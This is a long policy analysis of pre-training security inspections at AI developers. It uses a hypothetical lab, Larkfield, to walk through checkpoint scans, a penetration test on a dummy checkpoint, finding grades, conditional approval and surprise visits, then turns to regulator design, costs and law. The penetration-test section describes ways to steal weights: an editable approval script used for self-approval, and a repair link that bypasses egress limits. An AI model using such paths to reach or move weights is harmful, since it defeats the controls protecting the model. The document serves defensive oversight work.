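A clean sample is much weaker evidence against rare copies. If 1% of the locations held one, inspectors who sampled 59 locations would have only about a 45% chance of finding any, and they would need to check about 300 to get back to 95%. If only one location out of 4,000 held a copy, a sample of 59 would give them about a 1.5% chance of finding it. A clean sample therefore shows that unlisted checkpoints are not common at Larkfield, but it can't rule out the single copy that a thief would need.

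This is why the inspectors scan everything and use the sample to check the scan. NIST describes a representative sample as the basic level of coverage, and assessors can widen the coverage if they need more assurance. Larkfield must not choose the sample, because a developer that picks the locations will pick tidy ones, perhaps without meaning to.

In the 41st location, an inspector finds a complete checkpoint of the previous model. It belongs to a researcher who left in the spring. The scan missed it because the researcher's program had saved it in 400 pieces of 5 gigabytes each, well under the scan's size threshold. The inspectors change the scan to look for groups of similar files, run it again and find three more checkpoints.

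The payment card industry has had the same trouble with the scanners it uses to check companies' security. Mitch and colleagues report that some scanners did not consistently detect known weaknesses in independent tests. As a result, companies with serious unresolved flaws sometimes received certificates. Inspectors should therefore hide a few test files and check that a scanner finds them before relying on it.

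Neither the scan nor the sample covers a location missing from Larkfield's list, however large the sample is. The forgotten smallpox in Bethesda was in just such a place. Leads have to come from records that the security team does not keep:

- bills from cloud companies, including those that staff paid with a company card;
- purchase records for disks and servers;
- records of network traffic to addresses that nobody recognizes;
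- the accounts of people who have left;
- the staff themselves, if Larkfield promises not to punish anyone who owns up to a stray copy.

At Larkfield, the bills show a cloud account that a research manager opened two years ago. It holds only old test questions. Most such leads will probably turn up nothing sensitive, and an inspection team under time pressure will be tempted to stop following them.

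### Watching people work

NIST's guide to security testing says that reviewing documents shows only that direction and guidance exist, not that anyone has implemented the controls properly. The inspectors therefore spend four days with the people who do the work, including the night shift.

The inspectors start by picking five changes to the way the previous run saved or moved checkpoints. They pick them from the system's own records, not from a folder that Larkfield prepared, and ask for the approvals. Staff produce four. The change without an approval created the evaluation team's store. The engineer who made it saw it as a way to speed up testing and, like the staff of the Atlanta anthrax laboratory, probably saw no reason to ask. The missing approval shows that the system for approving changes can miss one that matters, though five changes are too few to estimate reliably how often this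 happens.

Next they ask an engineer to run a harmless, unapproved program on a machine that can read the weights. Anthropic limits which software can run on its staff's machines, and Thiergart and colleagues would allow only tested and cryptographically signed code inside a weight enclave. Larkfield has a similar rule, and the machine blocks the program. The inspectors then ask for the exceptions to the rule. One exception covers a folder where any researcher can put code, and the same program runs from there.

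Interviews work best one at a time, without a manager in the room. Inspectors can ask an employee to show them the last checkpoint the employee copied and explain why, then compare the answer with the log. If they ask only what the policy on copying checkpoints is, they will hear the policy rather than what happened. If several people give the same answer in the same words, somebody has probably coached them. An employee with something to lose may still say nothing, so the inspectors also give employees a confidential way to contact them later.

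At the data center, the inspectors find failed disks awaiting destruction in an unlocked cage beside the loading bay. Larkfield encrypts its disks and keeps the keys elsewhere, and when an inspector connects two of them to another machine, neither contains readable data. The cage still needs a lock. It looks as bad as the anthrax in CDC's hallway refrigerators, but the disks are a much smaller problem than the repair link, which nobody would have noticed by walking through the building.

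### Trying to steal the dummy

The penetration test is the most direct evidence the inspectors can get. At Larkfield, five testers have 15 working days to steal the dummy checkpoint. The test's rules depend on which attackers the testers are imitating. RAND's report helps in setting those rules because, as Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* notes, it estimates how feasible each of its 38 attacks is for different kinds of attacker. Since SL3 covers dishonest employees, the testers have to try from inside the company as well as from the internet.

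NIST advises testing from outside before testing from inside, especially if the same people do both, because what they learn inside would give them an unfair advantage. NIST also distinguishes tests that the technical staff know about from covert ones that only senior management has approved. Covert tests are slower, riskier and more expensive, and they are not designed to find every weakness. But they give a better picture of everyday security, because nobody is on special alert. Larkfield's test is covert, but one executive knows about it and can stop the staff from shutting down the cluster or calling the police.

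The testers spend nine days trying to break in from outside and fail. They then receive an ordinary research engineer's account, which has no permission to read the weights. On their second day with it, they discover that about 200 engineers can edit the script that supplies the second approval. They edit the script so that it also approves their own request, and by evening they can open the dummy.

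The inspectors already knew about the script, but they did not know that so many people could change it. According to NIST, most penetration tests look for combinations like this because several small weaknesses together can give an attacker more access than any one of them alone.

The testers then try to send the dummy out by the main route. An alarm goes off after 4 gigabytes, and Larkfield's security staff block the account 40 minutes later. So the limit and the alarm both worked on the one route they covered. The inspectors record this as carefully as the faults, since they need evidence for approval as well as refusal.

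#### What nine days of failure prove

A successful break-in proves that a weakness exists. Larkfield's managers might want to announce a failed attempt in a press release, but the failure shows only that these five people could not find a way in within nine days, from that starting point and under those rules.

A failed attempt to break in is some evidence of security, and the evidence is stronger if the team was likely to succeed when there was a way in. Suppose the inspectors thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance of a usable weakness, and that testers this good would find one 60% of the time if it existed. The test can fail because there is no weakness (a 50% chance) or because there is one and the testers miss it (50% times 40%, or 20%). After a failed test, the chance that a weakness exists is therefore 20 divided by 70, or about 29%. If the testers would have found it 90% of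 the time, the chance drops to about 9%, and if only 10% of the time, it drops just to about 47%.

All these percentages are guesses, and a regulator will rarely know how good its testers are. It could find out by copying part of a network, planting known weaknesses in the copy and counting how many each team finds. Without such a test, a developer could hire a weak team and get a clean report.

Even excellent testers work under limits. NIST points out that tests are often narrow and short, while real attackers "can take whatever time they need". Testers also generally avoid attacks that might damage the system, though thieves may use them. Larkfield's testers may not bribe a technician, threaten anyone's family or tamper with chips at the factory, so the test doesn't show whether those attacks would succeed. It also reveals little about the stray checkpoints, because testing is less likely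 than an examination to find faults in policy and configuration.

Penetration test results also go out of date. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with modest resources increasingly dangerous. If that is right, a network that holds off a skilled team in January might be breached in December by a mediocre team with better tools. A report on a penetration test should state the date of the test, the testers' starting point, how long they had and what they were forbidden to do.

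Inspectors can still learn from the failed attempt whether the defenders noticed it. If Larkfield's staff had spotted the outside attempt on the second day and blocked it, that would be better evidence than nine quiet days. They noticed nothing until the alarm. The testers may never have done anything worth noticing, or nobody may have been looking at the right logs, so the inspectors ask Larkfield to go back through the logs to find out which.

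### Sorting the findings

The inspectors grade each fault by what a thief could do with it. A fault is serious if an attacker of the required class could take a full copy without any other control failing, or if nobody could tell whether an attacker had taken one. It is moderate if a thief could use it only when something else also went wrong, and low if it would make little difference to a thief but falls short of good practice.

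| Finding | Grade | What Larkfield must do |
|---|---|---|
| The repair link bypasses the limit on outgoing data | Serious | Disconnect it before the run |
| A script supplies the second approval, and 200 engineers can edit it | Serious | Remove it before the run; let the testers try again |
| The evaluation store gives 41 extra people full checkpoints | Moderate | Move the team to a system that returns only answers |
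| Researchers can run unapproved code from an exempt folder | Moderate | End the exemption |
| Staff had forgotten four checkpoints of the previous model | Moderate | Delete them; scan every week |
| The cage of encrypted disks has no lock | Low | Lock it |

Some of these grades are debatable. The evaluation store could be graded serious, since a single dishonest person among the 41 could open a checkpoint. The inspectors grade it moderate because, with the repair link gone, that person would still have to get the file past the limit and the alarm. A reviewer who trusted the alarm less would grade it as more serious. Inspectors should write down their reasoning so that a second team can disagree with it.

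They don't add up the findings. Larkfield would have only six, which looks better than the median of 33 observations at new select agent laboratories, but two of the six could each cause it to lose the model. A scoring system would also encourage what one expert described to Mitch and colleagues as a "check-the-box" exercise, in which companies assume they are secure once they have completed the required steps.

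Larkfield then makes its repairs, and the inspectors repeat the tests that exposed the faults. The data center's owner unplugs the repair link, and a second attempt to send data over it fails. Larkfield replaces the script with a shift schedule so that someone is always awake to approve a restart. The testers get another three days with an ordinary engineer's account and can't open the dummy. As argued above, their failure shows that Larkfield has closed the path they used before and makes other paths somewhat less likely.

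### Approval, conditions or refusal

Larkfield should receive full approval if no serious fault remains, it has dealt with the moderate ones, and the inspectors have seen everything they asked to see. Most developers will still have something to fix, so conditional approval is likely to be the usual result, which makes its terms important.

The Defense Department has written such terms for its contractors. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program, a company at either of the two higher levels can hold a conditional status for at most 180 days (Federal Register, 2025). The rule requires a further assessment of the unmet requirements within that time, and the status expires if the company hasn't met them all (CustomsMobile). Contractors may postpone only certain requirements.

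It is not yet clear how well this works. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended the program's second phase on July 13, 2026, while it reviews the whole program. One aim of the review is to replace "bureaucratic compliance". In the meantime, the department relies on contractors' self-assessments and some government assessments.

The design is still worth borrowing, except for the 180-day deadline. Larkfield's training run takes 90 days, so Larkfield could finish the model, and perhaps have it stolen, before anyone checked the repairs. Deadlines for a training run should depend on how valuable the checkpoints have become. Larkfield gets 15 days from the start of the run to move the evaluation team and end the folder's exemption, because checkpoints from those first days are of little use to a thief. If it misses the deadline, it must pause the run and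 lock the existing checkpoints until it has made both changes.

Some faults can't wait even 15 days. Thiergart and colleagues focus on measures such as secure buildings and protections built into chips, which a developer has to plan years ahead and can't add at short notice. If the required security level depends on such a measure and the developer lacks it, the developer couldn't meet a condition to add it in time. The choices are to refuse the run, move it to a better site, or approve a smaller model that needs less protection.

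The inspectors should also refuse if a serious fault is still open, or if the developer has falsified a record or denies them access to something they need to see. Denied access will cause the most argument, because Larkfield might have good reasons to keep outsiders away from part of its code, and a cloud provider might not let anyone into its buildings. But an inspector who can't check a claim has no basis for approving it, whatever the reason. One compromise is to let a Larkfield engineer operate the computer while the inspector chooses what to look at.

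Inspectors should base their decision on whether the attackers named in the required security level could probably steal the weights. They should not refuse a run merely because they can imagine a successful theft, since at SL3 they can always imagine one by a capable state. Anthropic said in 2025 that the first version of its own safeguards would "almost certainly not be perfect", and a regulator that insisted on perfection would never approve a run.

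Larkfield fails that test in week seven, when both serious faults are still open, and passes it in week nine. It receives a conditional approval and starts the run on time. If the inspectors had arrived only a month before the run, it would have had to start late. The approval lists the site, the planned model, the security level and the two conditions, so that anyone can later tell whether Larkfield has exceeded it.

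### A visit on day 33

More than a third of the way through the run, two inspectors arrive without notice. They bring the approved map and access list, and begin by exporting the current settings for comparison, before anyone has time to fix discrepancies. They confirm that Larkfield has met its two conditions. They draw a new sample of storage locations. They also ask for the approvals for the three most recent changes to the cluster and find them all in order.

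The network settings don't match because the repair link is connected again. On day 21 a group of chips failed at night, the data center's owner asked for access, and a Larkfield engineer plugged in the cable. The engineer meant to remove it in the morning but went on vacation. Larkfield had proved in week nine that the link was disconnected, but no inspection before the run could have shown that it would stay disconnected.

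The inspectors now need to know what went out during those 12 days. The link's counter shows 40 gigabytes, which is 2% of the size of the weights. A thief would have had to compress the weights by a factor of 50 to fit them into that amount. Brown and colleagues consider that much compression possible, so the inspectors can't use the counter to rule out a theft.

The logs are more helpful. All 40 gigabytes came from a computer that collects fault reports from the chips. It has no permission to read checkpoints, and the checkpoint store has no record of a request from it. Larkfield's administrators cannot alter that record, because it goes straight to a system they don't control. The inspectors conclude that a theft is unlikely. Without these logs, the inspectors would have had to assume that the weights might have been stolen.

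The inspectors don't stop the run, because that would leave 33 days' worth of checkpoints where they are, and Larkfield can remove the cable in a minute. But they treat the lapse as serious, because the company's best defense didn't work for 12 days and nobody noticed. Larkfield has to physically block the port and install a program that compares the network settings with the approved ones every hour and reports any difference to both the inspectors and Larkfield's staff. The inspectors return on day 60, again without notice, and try to send a file through the link.

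## Who would inspect, with what authority and at what cost

The inspectors at Larkfield worked for a regulator that the United States does not have. Congress could create one or give the job to an existing agency, or developers could pay outsiders to inspect them. The five tests that GAO used in its 2017 audit of the Federal Select Agent Program are a good way to compare these choices. The office had earlier applied them to nuclear safety and to oil and gas, where accidents are rare but can do great harm:

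- Independence: the inspecting body is separate from the organizations it inspects.
- Ability to perform reviews: inspectors have the access and working knowledge to check compliance.
- Technical expertise: there are enough inspectors with the right skills.
- Transparency: the people most affected can get the key information.
- Enforcement: the inspecting body has clear and sufficient power to make organizations comply.

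The program fell short on all five. Its uneven penalties and its failure to identify the riskiest laboratory activities could have happened under any management. Its problems with independence and expertise had more to do with who was inspecting.

### A department that inspected itself

CDC and USDA both own laboratories that need certificates from the program they run. To reduce this conflict of interest, they agreed in 2012 that USDA inspectors would lead inspections of CDC's laboratories. In March 2015 they also agreed that CDC inspectors would lead inspections of every laboratory USDA owns. GAO found that by the end of that year, USDA inspectors had nevertheless led at least three inspections of laboratories that their own department owned or operated. One was at a laboratory belonging to APHIS, the agency that employs the inspectors.

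USDA officials said they had overlooked the amendment, and the program had no process to make sure anyone followed it. Carelessness is a believable explanation, and the audit did not report that the inspectors had been lenient. But the program's main protection against self-inspection, a sentence in a memorandum, failed within months.

Keeping inspectors separate from the laboratories also has drawbacks. Some USDA inspectors said they lacked the knowledge for parts of an inspection and relied on CDC inspectors, who at a CDC laboratory were colleagues of the people under inspection. Program officials saw advantages in staying close to the laboratories, because inspectors could ask CDC scientists about unfamiliar techniques and the program could respond quickly to emergencies such as the Army's anthrax shipments. Timothy Persons, who directed the audit as GAO's chief scientist, was not persuaded.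 "It's not like you can be an operator last week, a regulator this week," he told the Center for Public Integrity, a news organization.

Britain gives the work to the Health and Safety Executive, which owns none of the laboratories it oversees. It began overseeing laboratories after a smallpox outbreak in 1978, and took on animal pathogens after a laboratory accidentally released foot-and-mouth disease in 2007. In July 2017 it oversaw 434 high-containment laboratories. The Executive checks safety, but security for the most dangerous pathogens falls to police advisers working with the National Counter Terrorism Security Office, who inspect less often and on no set schedule. The British example is therefore good evidence that an independent body can oversee hundreds of laboratories, but weaker evidence about preventing theft. Government laboratories also still escape penalties despite the Executive's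 independence, because it cannot fine or prosecute other government bodies.

The United States made a similar change for nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until 1974, when Congress gave regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI regulator would have the same conflict of interest if it were part of a department that also promotes American AI or buys a lot of it.

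The nuclear regulator also keeps at least two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. At Larkfield, a resident inspector might have noticed the reconnected repair link in a day or two, instead of leaving it for a surprise visit 12 days later. But an inspector who works alongside the same engineers for years may start to see things their way, so postings should be short.

### What the 11 recommendations changed

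GAO lists all 11 of its recommendations to the program as implemented, with the last updates in 2020, though some of the changes are narrower than "implemented" suggests.

Under a 2015 agreement, USDA inspectors were not to lead inspections at any laboratory USDA owned. They broke it that November by leading an inspection of a laboratory belonging to the department's Agricultural Research Service. Under a procedure from December 2017, CDC inspectors lead at laboratories owned by APHIS, a USDA agency, and USDA inspectors lead at those owned by CDC. Staff now check this before each inspection, which should prevent another oversight, but the new procedure would allow USDA to lead the November 2015 inspection.

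An outside review in March 2019 made eight more recommendations on independence, and the program planned to have an independent board assess the remaining risks regularly. Both halves of the program stayed inside agencies that run laboratories. The audit had asked them only to assess the risks of that arrangement.

The auditors had also asked the program to identify the riskiest laboratory activities, and the program responded by scoring whole laboratories. The scores help decide which laboratory to visit, but not which experiment to inspect there. "Implemented" means that the agencies took steps the auditors accepted, which is not evidence that inspectors now catch more problems.

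### Finding people who can do the work

Most of the program's inspectors had advanced degrees, and most laboratories GAO interviewed thought the inspectors knew their job. But the program was short of people and time. In August 2017, 7 of CDC's 51 inspector positions were vacant. USDA had 11 positions, up from 7 two years earlier, and its inspectors said they generally spent 50% to 75% of their time traveling. USDA had asked a security specialist to inspect ventilation systems, which keep pathogens from escaping. Inspectors rarely attended conferences, partly because they competed for training money with scientists who had research to present.

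Staffing would probably be harder for an AI regulator. Few people understand both network break-ins and large training clusters, and AI companies can usually pay them more than a government can. The regulator's workload could also grow faster than its budget. Mitch and colleagues found that the office that enforces the US health privacy law lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints rose substantially. In biology, France and Germany ease the shortage of expertise by letting regulators consult panels of outside scientists. An AI regulator could similarly keep a small permanent staff and borrow specialists for penetration tests.

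Mitch and colleagues named several organizations that, as of 2025, might take on the work. The table adds private assessors and a new commission, and compares the candidates on the criteria where they differ most.

| Candidate | Independence | Access and expertise | Power to stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department | Its department also promotes American industry | Evaluates models, with developers' consent | None of its own |
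| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Does not build or promote AI | Already tests defense contractors' security | None over AI developers |
| General Services Administration | Buys technology for the government | Runs the approval scheme for cloud services; relies on outside assessors | Can only withhold federal business |
| Private assessors | Weak if the developer chooses and pays them | Probably the most skilled testers | None |
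| Industry consortium | Run by the companies it checks | Members know the systems well | Can expel a member and say so publicly |
| New independent commission | Separate from the start | Has to hire everyone | Whatever Congress grants |

No candidate meets every criterion. A sensible division would have a government body make the decision and private specialists attempt the break-ins. The government would choose the specialists, and the developer would pay a fixed fee. Dividing the work could leave responsibility unclear. The chief of staff to Representative Diana DeGette, whose committee oversaw the select agent program, told the Center for Public Integrity that with two agencies in charge, "nobody has full responsibility or ownership". One named official should therefore sign each approval.

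Transparency depends more on what the inspecting body's rules let it publish than on which body inspects. The select agent program does not reveal where registered laboratories are, which agents they hold or the details of their violations. Some experts and laboratories told GAO that more openness would build public trust, while many laboratories thought the program already shared enough. The nuclear regulator posts its inspection reports, although it withdrew some information after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

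An AI regulator could publish the date of each review, the required security level and whether the developer had fixed every serious fault. It could also warn other developers about a weakness, such as a script that approves its own requests, without naming the company where inspectors found it. The select agent program decided in 2018 to share common violations and equipment failures with laboratories in this way.

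### What inspections would cost

In the 2016 financial year, CDC had about $21 million to run its part of the program and USDA had about $5.5 million. The total of $26.5 million covered 276 registered laboratories, or about $96,000 each. CDC had about $88,000 for each of its 238 laboratories, and USDA had about $145,000 for each of its 38. A small program still has to pay for managers, training and travel. These figures exclude what the laboratories themselves spend on locks, staff and paperwork.

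A review of an AI developer would cost much more than $96,000. If ten specialists, each costing $500,000 a year with overheads, spent ten weeks on a review like Larkfield's, it would cost just under $1 million. If ten developers shared a budget the size of the select agent program's, each would get $2.65 million a year, enough for two reviews and some surprise visits. That is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that developing a leading model can cost. The developer would spend far more on its own security than the regulator would spend on reviewing it, especially at the security levels meant to stop nation-states.

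### What a late approval would do to a training run

Delay could easily cost more than the inspection. If Larkfield's 20,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for a day costs $960,000, about as much as the whole review.

In 2016, CDC took between 4 and 224 business days to issue an inspection report. If Larkfield could not start training until it had the report, and had no other use for the chips, the shortest wait would cost it nearly $4 million. The longest, about ten months, would cost $300 million, more than three times the $86 million rent for the training run. Even the program's 2025 average of 19 business days would cost about $26 million.

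These are upper estimates, because a developer would use the idle chips for other work, such as serving customers. But they leave out the harm of falling behind a competitor, which might matter more to the company.

Laboratories have had similar trouble changing their registrations. They told GAO that simple amendments took weeks or months and that adding laboratory space could take a year or more. One lost a grant because the program took over a year to approve an amendment for the research. If an AI developer had to wait a year to use a new cluster, the model it had planned might no longer be worth training.

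Slow approvals can also weaken security if people stop waiting for them. When the government's approval scheme for cloud services fell behind, some federal agencies used unapproved services, according to Mitch and colleagues.

A deadline would help, but the law would have to specify what happens if the regulator misses it. Automatic approval would let insecure developers start training whenever the regulator was short of staff, while automatic refusal would punish developers for the regulator's delay. As a compromise, if the inspectors had found no serious fault but had not finished, the developer could start on time and would have to pause after 15 days unless it had approval by then. This relies on the earliest checkpoints being of little use to a thief. The regulator should also issue its decision before finalizing the report.

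### What American law already allows

The select agent law itself is a poor basis for inspecting AI developers. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), written for the Institute for Law and AI, lists 15 legal powers roughly in order of usefulness, with the select agent program last.

Even on its broadest reading, the select agent law would cover only AI models that help make listed agents, which is too narrow for a general review of weight security. The law requires the health department to set up safeguards that keep listed agents from people who would use them for terrorism or other crimes. The department could claim that controlling a capable model is one of those safeguards, because the model might help a criminal make such an agent. But it has read its powers much more narrowly, and it has neither the staff nor the expertise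 to regulate general-purpose models. Bullock and colleagues thought the department might be able to regulate specialized biology tools, but that courts would probably find that a licensing system went beyond what Congress had authorized.

Other powers were more promising. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, that required developers to report, among other things, how they protected their model weights. President Trump later revoked the order. Bullock and colleagues also thought the government would probably make further use of export controls on AI, which it did in June 2026.

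On June 2, Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which forced the company to withdraw them. On June 26, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Lawfare reported in October that Anthropic's models had returned on July 1.

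The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework is voluntary in name only, because companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and objects mainly to the secrecy. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders can't tell whether a president is using it to favor a friendly company. The same objection would apply to a security review without published standards.

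These measures do little to prevent theft. The government stepped in when the models were ready for release, after their weights had existed for some time. Export controls can stop a company from sending weights abroad, but they won't stop a thief who ignores the licensing rules.

A compulsory review before training would almost certainly need a new law. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize any agency decision of great economic or political importance. It also warns that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI, and *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei) likewise describes political institutions as slow. Congress could partly address this by writing the duty to pass a review into law and letting the regulator update the technical standard.

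### Europe, the states and Amodei's proposal

The EU has gone further. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. But the AI Act provides for evaluations through software access to the model, including its source code, rather than visits to a data center. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers also argue the Act's research exemption covers companies' internal tests. The Commission can therefore punish a provider for poor security, but it has no clear power to inspect a cluster and delay a training run.

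California's SB 53 relies on disclosure and creates no inspectors. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own published framework. This makes the developer's voluntary commitments enforceable until it changes them. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. A state could send its own inspectors, but it would know less than the federal government about foreign intelligence services, and a developer might move its training to another state.

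The legislation that Dario Amodei outlined in November 2026 comes closer to what a pre-training review needs. It would include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Amodei's company, Anthropic, could afford such rules more easily than a small rival could, so the suspicion is reasonable. But it is not evidence that the rules would be bad, and the government could block Anthropic's training too.

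### Free speech and surprise visits

A developer could challenge a review in court, and one likely argument is free speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They discuss the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program in the 1990s and objected to needing a government license to publish it. A district court agreed that software could be speech. On appeal, the judges did not extend this to object code, the form that machines read, because it does not communicate with people. Weights look more like object code than an essay. However, the case is not binding, and the question remains open.

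Mark and Scher support restricting dangerous AI, and a developer's lawyers would argue differently. Still, a security review is easier to defend than most of the restrictions Mark and Scher consider, because inspectors check who can copy the model's weights, not what the model would output. The review would be harder to defend if the regulator stopped a developer from publishing its weights or research, which is another reason to end the review's requirements when a developer releases the weights.

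Surprise visits raise a separate problem, because the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let police inspect vehicle dismantlers without a warrant, reasoning that owners in a closely regulated industry expect less privacy. Such inspections are allowed only if the government has a substantial interest in regulating the business and needs warrantless inspections to do it. The law must also give owners notice that they may be inspected and limit when, where and what inspectors may search.

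The Court was stricter in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). It struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because an owner who refused could be arrested before any neutral official had reviewed the demand. The majority noted that the Court had treated only four industries as closely regulated: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and vehicle dismantling. It said hotels, unlike those four, posed no clear and significant risk to public welfare.

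AI developers have a much shorter history of regulation than gun dealers, which would weaken the case for inspecting them without a warrant. The government could reply that stolen model weights pose a serious risk to the public, but it would be unwise to design an inspection scheme that depends on courts accepting that argument.

Inspectors can get a warrant and still arrive unannounced. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court required warrants for workplace safety inspections but allowed judges to issue them without evidence of a violation if the inspectors had chosen the business under a neutral plan. Drawing lots would qualify. The two inspectors who arrived at Larkfield on day 33 could have obtained a warrant the week before without telling the company. The warrant would also have had to cover the data center, because another company owns it.

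The regulator could also make consent to surprise visits a condition of approval, and most developers would probably agree. A court might doubt that the consent was voluntary if a company could not train a model without giving it, so a warrant is a useful backup.

### RAND's four approaches

Mitch and colleagues drew on 17 interviews and on schemes in other industries to rate their four approaches. They interviewed few people who worked at AI companies and could not establish which existing schemes produce the best security.

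| Approach | Who checks | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Government auditors and penetration testers | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Accredited assessors whom the developer chooses | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Auditors accredited by a consortium | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
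| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody, unless the developer asks | Low | Low | Low |

#### Government-enforced standards

Only this approach would let an inspector stop a training run at a company that did not want a review. It also deals best with competition, since a company that spends money and time on security does not lose ground to one that skimps. In the version Mitch and colleagues sketch, developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours, and employees could report violations confidentially. Fines for the worst failures would start at $10 million, though Mitch and colleagues suggest capping the total at a share of revenue, such as 2%.

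How closely a training run is inspected would depend heavily on where Congress sets the thresholds. Under the proposed tiers, the strictest rules would apply above 10²⁶ training operations. A run like Larkfield's might use about 6 × 10²⁵, which would put it in the middle tier, with yearly audits but no government penetration test. The auditors could easily have missed the script that 200 engineers could edit.

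The main objections are that such rules could slow American developers while Chinese ones carry on, and that small companies would struggle to pay for them. Small firms already say that security rules keep them out of defense work. Lighter rules for less capable models would help, but a very capable model is worth stealing even if a small company owns it. Basing that company's fees on its revenue would be safer than exempting it from the rules.

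Capture is harder to prevent. With only five to ten companies to inspect, the regulator would hire from them, and its staff might hope to return. Rotating inspectors and having a second team repeat some inspections would make favoritism easier to spot. Politicians could also capture the regulator, the danger the Center for American Progress sees in the current framework. Requiring the regulator to explain its decisions in writing and letting companies appeal quickly to a court would give some protection.

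Even a strong law can lapse. CISA can no longer enforce the program that protected chemical plants from theft and sabotage, because its legal authority expired in 2023.

#### Authorization for federal use

The government could start these reviews without waiting for Congress by refusing to buy AI from developers that had not passed one. This would extend the existing approval scheme for cloud services. Mitch and colleagues note that federal agencies can use leading models through cloud services approved under that scheme, even though the developers need not apply the full set of controls to the computers where they build the models.

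The burden is moderate because a developer can decline to sell to the government, but for the same reason the approach would not reach a company with plenty of private customers. The proposed security levels may also be too ambitious. A model that handles secret or top secret data would need the equivalent of SL5, which RAND said in 2024 nobody could yet achieve, so the government would have to relax the rule or go without such models. Because developers choose their own assessors, an assessor that finds too many problems may lose customers. The government could fix this by assigning assessors.

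#### Industry certification

Developers understand their own systems, and they may take rules more seriously if they helped write them. A consortium could also update its standard faster than a government department could. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without reviewing its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants.

The electricity industry shows the limits of this approach. For years its own organization set voluntary standards, which some companies did not fully follow. In 2005 Congress gave the organization power to penalize violators. An AI consortium would have no such power at first. Its members would also write the standards they were inspected against, and could make them easy for themselves or too expensive for newcomers. Agreements between competitors can also break antitrust law, though Bullock and colleagues note that regulators said in 2014 that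 the law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information.

#### Self-regulation with government help

Under this approach, the government would share intelligence about attackers, lend developers its penetration testers and help vet their staff. A company cannot buy a classified warning about a foreign intelligence service, so this help could be more useful than another audit. It would impose no burden and could begin at once.

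Voluntary government testing would do least for the companies that most need attention, because a developer that does not want testers in its network does not have to invite them. Competition makes this worse, since a rival may get ahead while a developer spends time on security. The government's help would still be useful under the other three approaches, and developers who had worked with its testers voluntarily would be better prepared for a compulsory inspection.
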